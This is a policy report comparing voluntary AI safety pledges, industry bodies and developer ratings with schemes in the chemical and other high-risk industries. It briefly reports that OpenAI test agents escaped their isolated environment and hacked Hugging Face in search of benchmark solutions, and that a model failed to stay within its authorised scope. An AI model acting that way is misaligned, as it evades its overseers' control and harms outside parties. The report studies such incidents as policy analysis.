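# Voluntary AI safety standards and public ratings of AI developers, compared with other high-risk industries

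## What voluntary standards and ratings are, and how they could change behaviour

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, largely set their own safety rules. According to Tam's November 2026 legal survey, *United States*, the US federal government has mostly favoured voluntary safeguards, while several states have begun to legislate. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical incidents and publish a safety framework, a developer's own policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

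In September 2026 three of the leading developers proposed to regulate themselves. OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, unnamed sources said in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they had first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The new authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting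 incidents and certifying auditors. As of late September the companies had not said what the authority could do to a member that broke the rules.

The same companies doubt that self-policing will suffice. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on their field, VandeHei and Allen reported in the Axios column *AI leaders beg* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in Ya Libnan's 2026 reprint of the column). Some outside critics want to skip the industry body. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that Congress should create an expert agency.

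Chemical makers, nuclear operators, airlines, stockbrokers and hospitals have had voluntary rules or public ratings for decades, and researchers have measured what several of those schemes achieved. Their findings are the closest thing to evidence on what AI companies' promises will achieve.

### The basic terms

A voluntary standard is a written set of safety practices that no law requires a firm to adopt. For example, a swimming club might follow a published guideline on lifeguard numbers where no law sets the number. Such a standard is voluntary only in the legal sense. A large customer may refuse to deal with suppliers that ignore it, which leaves those suppliers little real choice.

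Firms often write such standards together through an industry consortium, a body that competing firms fund and govern to do joint work. For example, electronics companies maintain the Bluetooth standard, which connects phones to wireless headphones, through the Bluetooth Special Interest Group. A low-burden standard is deliberately short and cheap to follow so that many firms, including small ones, will adopt it. An example is a one-page hygiene checklist that a street market gives its stallholders.

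A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that both makes and enforces rules for its members, often under powers given by law. A football association that fines and suspends its own clubs works in much the same way. FINRA is the example the AI companies have in mind.

Third-party certification and a legal backstop can strengthen any of these arrangements. In third-party certification, an outside auditor confirms that a firm meets a standard, as an inspector does before a farm may label its eggs organic. A legal backstop is a regulator or court that can act when voluntary arrangements fail.

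A developer rating is a published grade or rank that an outside body gives a firm for its safety practices or results, much like the stars a new car gets in a crash test. An outside body can rate a firm without its consent, whereas a voluntary standard binds only the firms that sign up.

### Why competitors would bind themselves

Firms have several reasons to sign up to voluntary safety standards, even though spending money and time on safety seems to put them at a disadvantage to rivals that don't.

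Each firm has a stake in how careful its competitors are, because the public and its representatives rarely distinguish between firms after an accident. The chemical industry launched Responsible Care, its joint safety programme, after the 1984 Bhopal disaster, which had happened at one company's plant. A smaller episode of this kind occurred in AI on 10 November 2026, when the Australian government released the recommendations of a review into an OpenAI agent's infiltration of a government health website. On the same day, it announced mandatory protections for all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in the country, with a new regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists security controls, independent evaluation and rapid incident reporting among the proposed duties, which would also apply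 to OpenAI's competitors.

Firms also sign pledges to forestall regulation, a motive known as regulatory pre-emption (in American law, "pre-emption" also means a federal statute overriding state ones). A firm that expects a binding rule may prefer to write a milder one itself, and lawmakers may turn to other issues if they see the industry behaving tolerably. The strength of this motive depends on how likely regulation seems. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, argues that backsliding is risky for a company only if governments and the public are paying attention. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Democratic victories in the 2026 midterm elections and public worry about AI have made safety legislation more likely in the United States.

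A wish to pre-empt regulation only partly explains the AI companies' behaviour, since several of them are asking for laws. A less flattering motive, hampering smaller rivals, could explain both their voluntary pledges and their calls for legislation. Ya Libnan reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups cannot. The head of the Canadian AI company Cohere has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Both men have their own interests in the dispute. Still, established companies can gain from costly rules whether a legislature or a consortium writes them, so a company's support for rules is weak evidence that it cares about safety.

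Voluntary rules can also lead to regulation. In the early days of flying, airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations, and Wildeford notes that these practices later became the foundation for federal aviation rules. On this account, lawmakers can learn from a voluntary standard what is workable before they make it compulsory, so a firm that joins to avoid regulation may end up helping to draft it.

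Buyers and insurers can reward good practice directly. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws on research into nuclear security by Decker and Rauhut. The judges, attorneys and insurers they consulted confirmed that thorough records of how a firm governs its risks can significantly reduce its exposure to liability and improve its access to insurance and finance. However, nuclear insurers have been gaining experience since the 1950s, and it is far from clear that anyone can yet price the risk of a frontier model as confidently.

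The last reason is negligence law. A firm that carelessly harms someone can owe damages, and American courts often judge carelessness by looking at what comparable firms do. Wildeford describes how a voluntary practice could gain legal weight this way if firms adopt it consistently to deal with a recognised risk, experts come to regard it as sound, and it becomes common, though not necessarily universal. An injured party can then cite the practice as the standard of reasonable care. A company can defend itself by showing that it followed the practice, but would have to justify its conduct if it had not.

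Common practice does not settle whether a company was negligent, though. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs carried none, but the court still found that the owner had breached his duty, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. An industry that agrees on a weak standard therefore cannot rely on it as a defence. Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary documents such as the AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US standards agency NIST, already have potential legal force.

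The word "potential" matters here because the argument applies precedent from older industries to a new one. The argument is also weaker for the largest harms, because courts act after the harm and the damages from a catastrophe could exceed what a company is able to pay. The nuclear industry faced this problem early. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American operators' liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to them, and Kierans and colleagues point out that a cap on liability does not limit the harm itself. The prospect of a lawsuit ought to make a developer careful about losses it could pay for and survive, but it gives much less reason for care about larger ones.

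### Free-riding and the club problem

Most of these rewards are shared, which tempts firms to free-ride, that is, to enjoy a scheme's good name without doing what its rules require. A firm can free-ride by signing up and changing nothing, or do something similar by never joining and still profiting when the whole industry looks safer. Wildeford describes the AI version as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody defected. Developers that ignore safety move faster and spend less, which puts pressure on careful developers to do the same.

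The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash developed the best-known theory of how a voluntary scheme might overcome free-riding. They treat the scheme as a club. In economics, a club good is something that members can share without using it up and that non-members can be excluded from. In a voluntary scheme, members share its reputation. They can display the scheme's name and benefit from what customers, regulators and neighbours think of it. Restricting the name to members stops outsiders from benefiting for free, but some members may still sign up and then fail to comply. Potoski and Prakash argue that a club needs "swords" to deal with these members, by which they mean outside audits, public disclosure of results, and penalties.

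Suppose membership is worth *b* a year to a firm, and following the rules costs it *c* a year. A firm that intends to comply joins only if *b* is greater than *c*. Once inside, it could save *c* by ignoring the rules, so it has a financial reason to follow them only if *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the club catches a violation and *L* is what the firm loses if caught. If the club has no audits, *p* is close to zero and the firm has little financial reason to follow even a cheap rule. The same is true if getting caught carries no penalty and nobody outside the club cares, because *L* is then close to zero.

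Stricter rules raise *c*. They may also raise *b*, because a demanding club has a better reputation, but only if outsiders believe that its members comply. So a club faces a trade-off between strict rules and wide membership. A strict club attracts few firms, probably those that were already careful, and doesn't change how the rest of the industry behaves. A lenient club can enrol nearly every firm, but customers then learn almost nothing from a firm's membership.

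The plan for an AI standards authority already shows signs of this. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language article for the financial site Wallstreetcn, reported that the membership rules were still undecided in September and that the organisers did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many developers of openly downloadable models. Developers' size also complicates the trade-off. Sacks objected that Amodei's proposals impose fixed costs, which big labs can absorb but makers of small custom models cannot. He was criticising a proposed law, but the same problem applies to a voluntary rule, because a given *c* is trivial for a company with billions in revenue and prohibitive for one with ten employees. Low-burden standards are an attempt to avoid this problem by keeping *c* low for everyone, but this means they can require only basic measures.

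### How a rating works

A rating has no members to recruit and no rules to enforce. It publishes information, and its effect depends on who reacts.

Buyers may switch to better-rated firms, but only if they see the grade, understand it, care about it and have an alternative. It also helps a lot if the grade covers their own safety, as crash-test ratings do for drivers. A grade for how well an AI developer guards against the theft of its models, or their use in making weapons, concerns risks that fall mostly on people who never bought the product, so customers have less reason to pay extra for a better-rated one.

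Ratings may influence managers even if no customers switch to a competitor. Executives dislike seeing their company at the bottom of a published table, and a poor grade gives its safety staff something to show the board. For this to work, the people in charge only have to know about the rating and think their peers know about it too.

The remaining audience is staff and investors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes that for years he has asked recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Those companies, he writes, almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This is plausible in a field where only a few thousand people have the necessary skills, but the evidence is the recollection of one interested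 party, who gives no count. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, from the newsletter thezvi, adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have reason to cite the practice even if it didn't affect their decision, so rivals may overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

Anthropic became a listed company in mid-November 2026, so investors can now respond quickly to news about safety by trading its shares. A delay for safety reasons may reassure them about lawsuits, or may worry them that the company is falling behind a competitor. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10% on the day Amodei announced the postponement of a new model, but The Business Times describes the rise as a rebound from a slide the week before. One day's trading is too little evidence to tell whether investors welcomed the postponement or the shares were just recovering.

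### Three tests of success

People who say that a scheme worked may mean very different things, and much of the disagreement over self-regulation comes from mixing them up.

Adoption is the number of firms that have signed, which is easy to count. Around the Paris summit, seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, published safety frameworks or reported on their commitments. Every company that joined the 2026 White House accord, a voluntary pledge with no penalties, would count as an adopter on the day it signed.

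Changed practice means that a firm does something it would not otherwise have done. This is harder to establish, partly because pledges can lapse. Google announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, but according to Wildeford it withdrew that commitment in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. The cause of a change is also hard to identify. Anthropic changed its practice when it decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, but it made that decision alone, and no standard required it.

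Voluntary standards and ratings are ultimately meant to reduce harm, such as deaths, injuries, spills or thefts, but this is the effect that schemes can least often demonstrate. Researchers can count accidents when they are frequent, but a quiet period reveals little if accidents are rare and enormous. If an industry has one major accident every 20 years on average, at random, it has about a 61% chance of getting through any given decade without one, even if nobody improves anything. Ten years without a major accident after the launch of a voluntary standard would therefore be weak evidence that the standard worked. For such hazards, researchers have to rely on near misses, inspection findings and other signs of practice, and then argue that better practice leads to less harm.

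### Why raw figures mislead

Even plentiful data can mislead, because firms choose whether to join. Members may already have differed from non-members before joining, and this difference, called a selection effect, can be mistaken for an effect of the scheme. If the cleanest factories sign up first, members will look cleaner than non-members even if the scheme does nothing. A useful scheme may look harmful if the dirtiest factories join to protect their reputations. Comparing members with their own past avoids this problem, but better technology, changing fuel prices and stricter regulation over the same years can also be mistaken for effects of the scheme.

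A common remedy is to compare the change among members with the change among outsiders over the same period. The figures below are invented.

| | Yearly fall in emissions before the scheme | Yearly fall after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 3% | 4% | +1 point |
| Outsiders | 3% | 5% | +2 points |

The members' press release writes itself. Their emissions were falling by 3% a year, they joined, and the fall quickened to 4%. A member that emitted 100 tonnes at the start would emit about 81.5 tonnes after five years, compared with 85.9 on its old trend. Every one of those numbers is accurate. But the outsiders, who signed nothing, sped up by two points in the same years. The estimated effect of the scheme is the members' change minus the outsiders' change:

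(4 − 3) − (5 − 3) = −1 percentage point a year.

On this estimate, the scheme slowed its members' improvement. If they had improved as much as the outsiders, the same firm would have reached 77.4 tonnes. One possible reason is that membership reduced the pressure to improve, because regulators and neighbours watched the outsiders more closely.

The calculation, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that without the scheme, the members' rate of improvement would have changed by as much as the outsiders' did. Nobody can observe whether that is true, though the identical 3% falls beforehand make it more believable. Perhaps the members had already made their cheap cuts and joined just as further progress was getting expensive, in which case they would have lagged even without the scheme. Or perhaps the outsiders copied the members' methods without joining. The scheme would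 then have helped both groups, but the outsiders' improvement would make it look less effective in the comparison.

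## AI companies' joint guidelines and safety pledges

AI companies already have a club of the sort that Potoski and Prakash describe, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum produces guidance on how to develop powerful models safely. Separately, most leading developers have signed public pledges about their own conduct, at the White House in 2023 and 2026 and in Seoul in 2024.

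### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*. Each of the six members has one seat on the board, and most of the people in those seats work on policy or public affairs. To join, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, has a documented record of safety work, and intends to contribute.

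The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to July 2026. The technical reports, which deal with safety frameworks, cover how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, where to set the thresholds that trigger extra precautions, which precautions to take, how to use outside assessors and, since February 2026, how to manage advanced cyber risks. The briefs are more tentative, and eight have "preliminary", "emerging" or "early" in their titles. A May 2025 brief describes a growing consensus among developers on how capable a model must be in biology before it needs closer testing or stronger safeguards, though the Forum's annual report says only that such a model "may require" them.

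The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, to which the Forum's four founding members and several philanthropic donors contributed $12 million. One grant paid for a 322-question test on practical virology, which developers can use to check whether a model could help someone with dangerous laboratory work.

In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information that they might otherwise keep from competitors. It covers weaknesses in models, such as ways to bypass their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum published a progress update in February 2026 and a brief on incident reporting that May. Its annual report gives no figure for how much information the members have shared, so outsiders cannot tell from it how often they use the agreement.

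The Forum has little power over companies once they join. Its annual report describes no audits of members, penalties or procedure for expelling them. In Potoski and Prakash's terms, it is a club without "swords", or means of enforcement. As far as its published documents show, a member could ignore all five technical reports without consequence, except perhaps a worse reputation among its peers.

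### The White House commitments of 2023

AI companies made their first large public pledge through the Biden White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple in July 2024. They promised to have people attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and to share what they learned about risks. They also agreed to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-made sound and images, publish what their models could and could not do, research the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

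*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) notes that the July version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. The September version covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. The signatories said they intended to keep to the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force.

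After Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, a reporter asked all 16 companies whether they would keep the voluntary commitments they had made to the Biden administration. Only some said explicitly that they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the companies had kept their promises by splitting the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. The promise to secure model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees could access the weights. The researchers then looked for evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored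 all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

| Signed | Share of the 30 indicators satisfied | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Adobe 50%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
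| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

(The paper prints 37% for Adobe, but its averages only work if the figure is 50%.) The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored highest, averaging 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. That gap looks very much like a selection effect, because the Forum admits companies that can document their safety work and the study gives points for documents. On the indicator for sharing information about risks, seven companies scored largely because of Forum membership itself. The commitments also suit some companies better than others. As Wang and colleagues note, a promise to guard model weights makes little sense for a firm that mostly doesn't develop models.

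Early signing doesn't clearly explain the gap either. Six of the seven companies in the first group belong to the Forum, so the effects of signing early and of Forum membership are almost impossible to separate. The exception, Inflection, signed with the others in July 2023 but scored only 37%. Its score doesn't support the idea that signing early made the difference, though a single company is limited evidence.

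The companies scored highest on promises that were easy to keep or also good for business. All 16 described what their models can do, which also serves as advertising. Labelling of sound and images had the highest average score, 92%, but half the companies received their points because they made no models that generate sound or images. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

On the security of model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but with 11 zeros and no perfect scores the average cannot exceed 21%.) The average score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%, and eight companies scored zero. A company has little reason to keep such a reward quiet, since it can attract only people who know about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to give the government non-public information about their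 models, and no company satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ a lot from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could stay silent about the others without breaking them. A zero for security may mean that a company has weak protections, or that it doesn't want to describe its security measures to potential thieves. The scoring could also be too generous. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

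A score taken at a single date cannot show that the pledge changed anything. Google and Salesforce published updates on their progress, which suggests that the pledge prompted some openness, but FedScoop cautioned that companies may have been doing much of this work anyway. When MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories in 2024 what they had done, six replied. Wang and colleagues note that its reporter found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information or reporting to the public.

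### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The pledge that 16 companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, to write and publish safety frameworks, is easier to check. Eleven months later, in a post introducing its technical reports, the Frontier Model Forum counted 12 major developers that had done so, including the six Forum members, Nvidia, xAI and the Korean company Naver. The Forum did not state how many of the 12 had signed in Seoul, so its count does not give a compliance rate, but it implies that at least four of the 16 signatories had not published a framework.

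Publishing a framework is easy, because each company writes its own and decides how strict to make it. A typical framework sets a capability threshold for each severe risk, such as help with biological weapons, and calls for extra safeguards when a model gets close to it. The Forum acknowledges that companies still differ significantly in how they do this. Counting frameworks therefore measures little beyond adoption. Frameworks are hardest to follow when a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready, and several developers had originally promised to stop in that situation.

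### Pauses promised and pauses taken

In 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades AI developers, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The institute has long campaigned for tougher action on catastrophic AI risks, and several reviewers share its concerns, so a harsh verdict was to be expected.

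Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. According to Semafor's headline, the purpose of the change was to avoid slower development.

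Many people at the leading companies share the worry behind that condition. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a statement in July 2026 that every company faces pressure not to slow down on its own. The signatories, who included Amodei and four of Anthropic's other founders, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI research if necessary. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, said he would prefer the companies to design such arrangements voluntarily before the government stepped in.

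There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's change. If the most careful developer stops and its rivals carry on, less careful people may build the same dangerous models. But the new condition cancels the promise when it would be hardest to keep. The old pledge was most useful for a company in a close race, which has much more reason to talk itself out of pausing than a company far ahead of its competitors.

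OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, however, though no pledge required it. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The agents had been given a benchmark of hacking problems and, according to OpenAI as reported by The Decoder, concluded that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training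 environments for several weeks. It later decided to delay training its next model. Grande (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360 that the leaders of both companies cited their recent pauses when they called for tighter rules on 30 November.

These episodes weaken the argument that no company can slow down alone, since companies were able to pause briefly even in a close race. However, several of the pauses followed embarrassing incidents, when customers and governments were watching, and each company decided for itself when to stop and restart. Outsiders have no standard for judging such pauses. If a company pledges in advance to pause under specific conditions, they can object when it doesn't.

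### The White House accord of 2026

The newest pledge is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

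The accord replaced a somewhat more intrusive plan. In June the president had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government itself to examine frontier models before release, according to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Under the accord, the companies arrange the checks, in much the same way as banks and listed companies do. Managers build controls, an internal team tests them, an outside auditor tests them again, and a committee of directors reads the results.

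The broadcaster CNA reported that on 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies, with SpaceX taking xAI's place, and the White House announced dates for some of these steps.

| Layer | What each company promised | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
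| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and make sure that problems get fixed | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The accord has one fairly specific goal, which recent events explain. Each company will try to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Most of the rest of the accord is general. The December dates make it easier to tell whether a company is late, but the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards have to exist, so an auditor may start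 work with no definite standards to audit against. CNA describes the standards as *internal*, which leaves each company free to set its own.

*Trump's AI Accord*, a commentary by lawyers on Mondaq, notes that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what makes an auditor independent, how to test, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. No federal agency supervises compliance. A board committee that learns of a serious problem is supposed to make sure the company fixes it, but the committee doesn't have to delay a release in the meantime.

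OpenAI appears to be the only signatory so far to have named outside evaluators in connection with the accord. In September Amodei had already committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators, which means giving outside experts continuing access to a company's internal work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match him. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study how AI models behave. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will receive some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, depending on the task, including source code, training data, partly trained models and conversations with staff.

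Apollo will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and will check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess the models' alignment (whether they do what their developers intend) and, separately, how OpenAI monitors them, with a focus on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Transluce will search for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will help to analyse and debug models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

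This is far deeper access than anyone could get from public documents, and it addresses the main weakness of the 2023 commitments, the lack of any way to verify them. But some of the four may not be auditors in the accord's sense. Goodfire's work sounds closer to engineering support than to an independent check. OpenAI also chose its own evaluators, and a company that chooses and pays its auditor can influence what the auditor reports, as an experiment with factory inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat showed (described in the section on chemicals). The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would certify auditors, which might help, though the companies being audited would also run the authority.

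The accord's signatories agreed that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A federal task force announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (by about the start of February 2027), just after the last of the accord's dates.

### Could a regulator punish a broken promise?

None of these pledges has its own penalty, but Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bars "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long used it against companies that broke their own privacy policies, and the same reasoning could extend to AI safety. Although developers don't have to promise to test their models under close supervision, a developer that publicly makes this promise while knowing it isn't doing so deceives the customers who rely on it.

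California is trying a state version of this argument. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs over several weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state still has to prove these allegations. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every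 major AI lab has identified, and that the company has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Bonta's lawyers allege more than deception. The state law they cite covers "unfair" as well as "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and they also call OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance. A private class action over the same incident relies on a law against computer hacking, and its lawyers argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse OpenAI. Neither hacking law nor nuisance law requires a company to have promised anything, which helps when the victim is a bystander.

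A case about a broken pledge would be harder because the FTC generally has to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and much of what AI companies have pledged is too vague for that. Two researchers who had studied the 2023 commitments closely still disagreed on about a quarter of their initial judgements. A court would struggle to decide, for example, whether a company had "empowered" its trust and safety team. OpenAI's alleged assurances about its testing would be easier to challenge because they describe what the company was already doing.

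Deception law is also hard to apply to promises about the future, because a company that changes its mind has not necessarily lied. Anthropic, for example, announced its new policy on pausing, so a customer who subscribed the following month could read the current version and would find it hard to claim that the old one had misled them. The law is more useful against a company that keeps advertising a practice after quietly giving it up.

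The FTC would also have to want to bring such a case. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC, when he listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. But the next day, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. It is unclear whether that investigation concerns their safety promises.

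Even successful enforcement could weaken companies' pledges. If regulators punish companies for breaking specific promises but not those that promised nothing, lawyers will advise their clients to promise less, or to write that they "aim to" do things. Legislators could reduce that temptation by requiring companies to disclose certain facts, such as an auditor's findings. A false statement about those findings would be much easier to prosecute than a broken commitment to "robust" controls.

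## Chemicals: the Responsible Care programme

Chemical manufacturers have run a joint safety programme, Responsible Care, for about 40 years. In its early years it had as few means of enforcement as the AI companies' pledges have now. It began in Canada, where its guiding principles grew out of a study of the industry's leaders in the early 1980s, according to von Knebel's *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Canadian trade association then made the programme compulsory for its members. Its American counterpart, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), followed in October 1989. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of the programme, according to a case study by Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

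Bhopal hurt every chemical company because most people could not tell one from another. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the American industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Dow Canada found in a survey that people within six kilometres of its plants had specific opinions about Dow, while people further away judged it by the industry as a whole. Nash, who has compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, observes that associations have imposed them only in industries that the public or the government sees as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

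Chemical firms also had financial reasons to support the programme. Some insurance brokers cut environmental liability premiums by up to 30% for firms that could show progress on the codes, and the industry's leaders hoped their own programme would prevent more expensive regulation.

### What the codes asked of members

Every member of the American association had to accept ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes dealt with emergency planning, pollution, process safety (preventing fires, explosions and leaks), workers' health, transport, and the handling of products by suppliers and customers. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that the codes told firms which activities to carry out but let them choose their own targets. The pollution code called for an "ongoing reduction of wastes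 and releases" without saying by how much, so in principle a company could have complied by using less office paper.

Each firm graded itself once a year on a six-point scale, from taking no action to reassessing existing practices. Its chief executive signed the form, and nobody from outside checked it. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association told members to move at their own pace, as long as they reported progress. Its stated policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had expelled no one by the early 2000s.

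The association had reasons to be lenient with firms that broke the codes. American competition law limits how far rivals can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement, and the board consisted of executives from the firms it was supposed to discipline. The large companies behind the programme, such as Dow and Union Carbide, also wanted small firms to take part, since an accident at any of them could damage the whole industry's reputation. If the association had expelled a careless firm, the firm could have kept making chemicals without being bound by the codes.

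So the association relied on embarrassment and advice. Chief executives met regularly to compare progress, and well-run companies offered to help slower ones. From 1996, members could also have their peers review their management systems. About 60% did, but the association did not routinely publish the results.

### Did members cut their toxic emissions?

King and Lenox tested whether gentle pressure was enough. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which American factories report their yearly emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of those firms took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 did by 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would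 expect from a plant of the same size and line of business.

Members polluted more than similar non-members when the programme started, so King and Lenox compared rates of improvement instead of emission levels. After they adjusted for starting emissions, size and several other characteristics, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, at 0.045 a year on a scale where the standard deviation across firms was 0.8.

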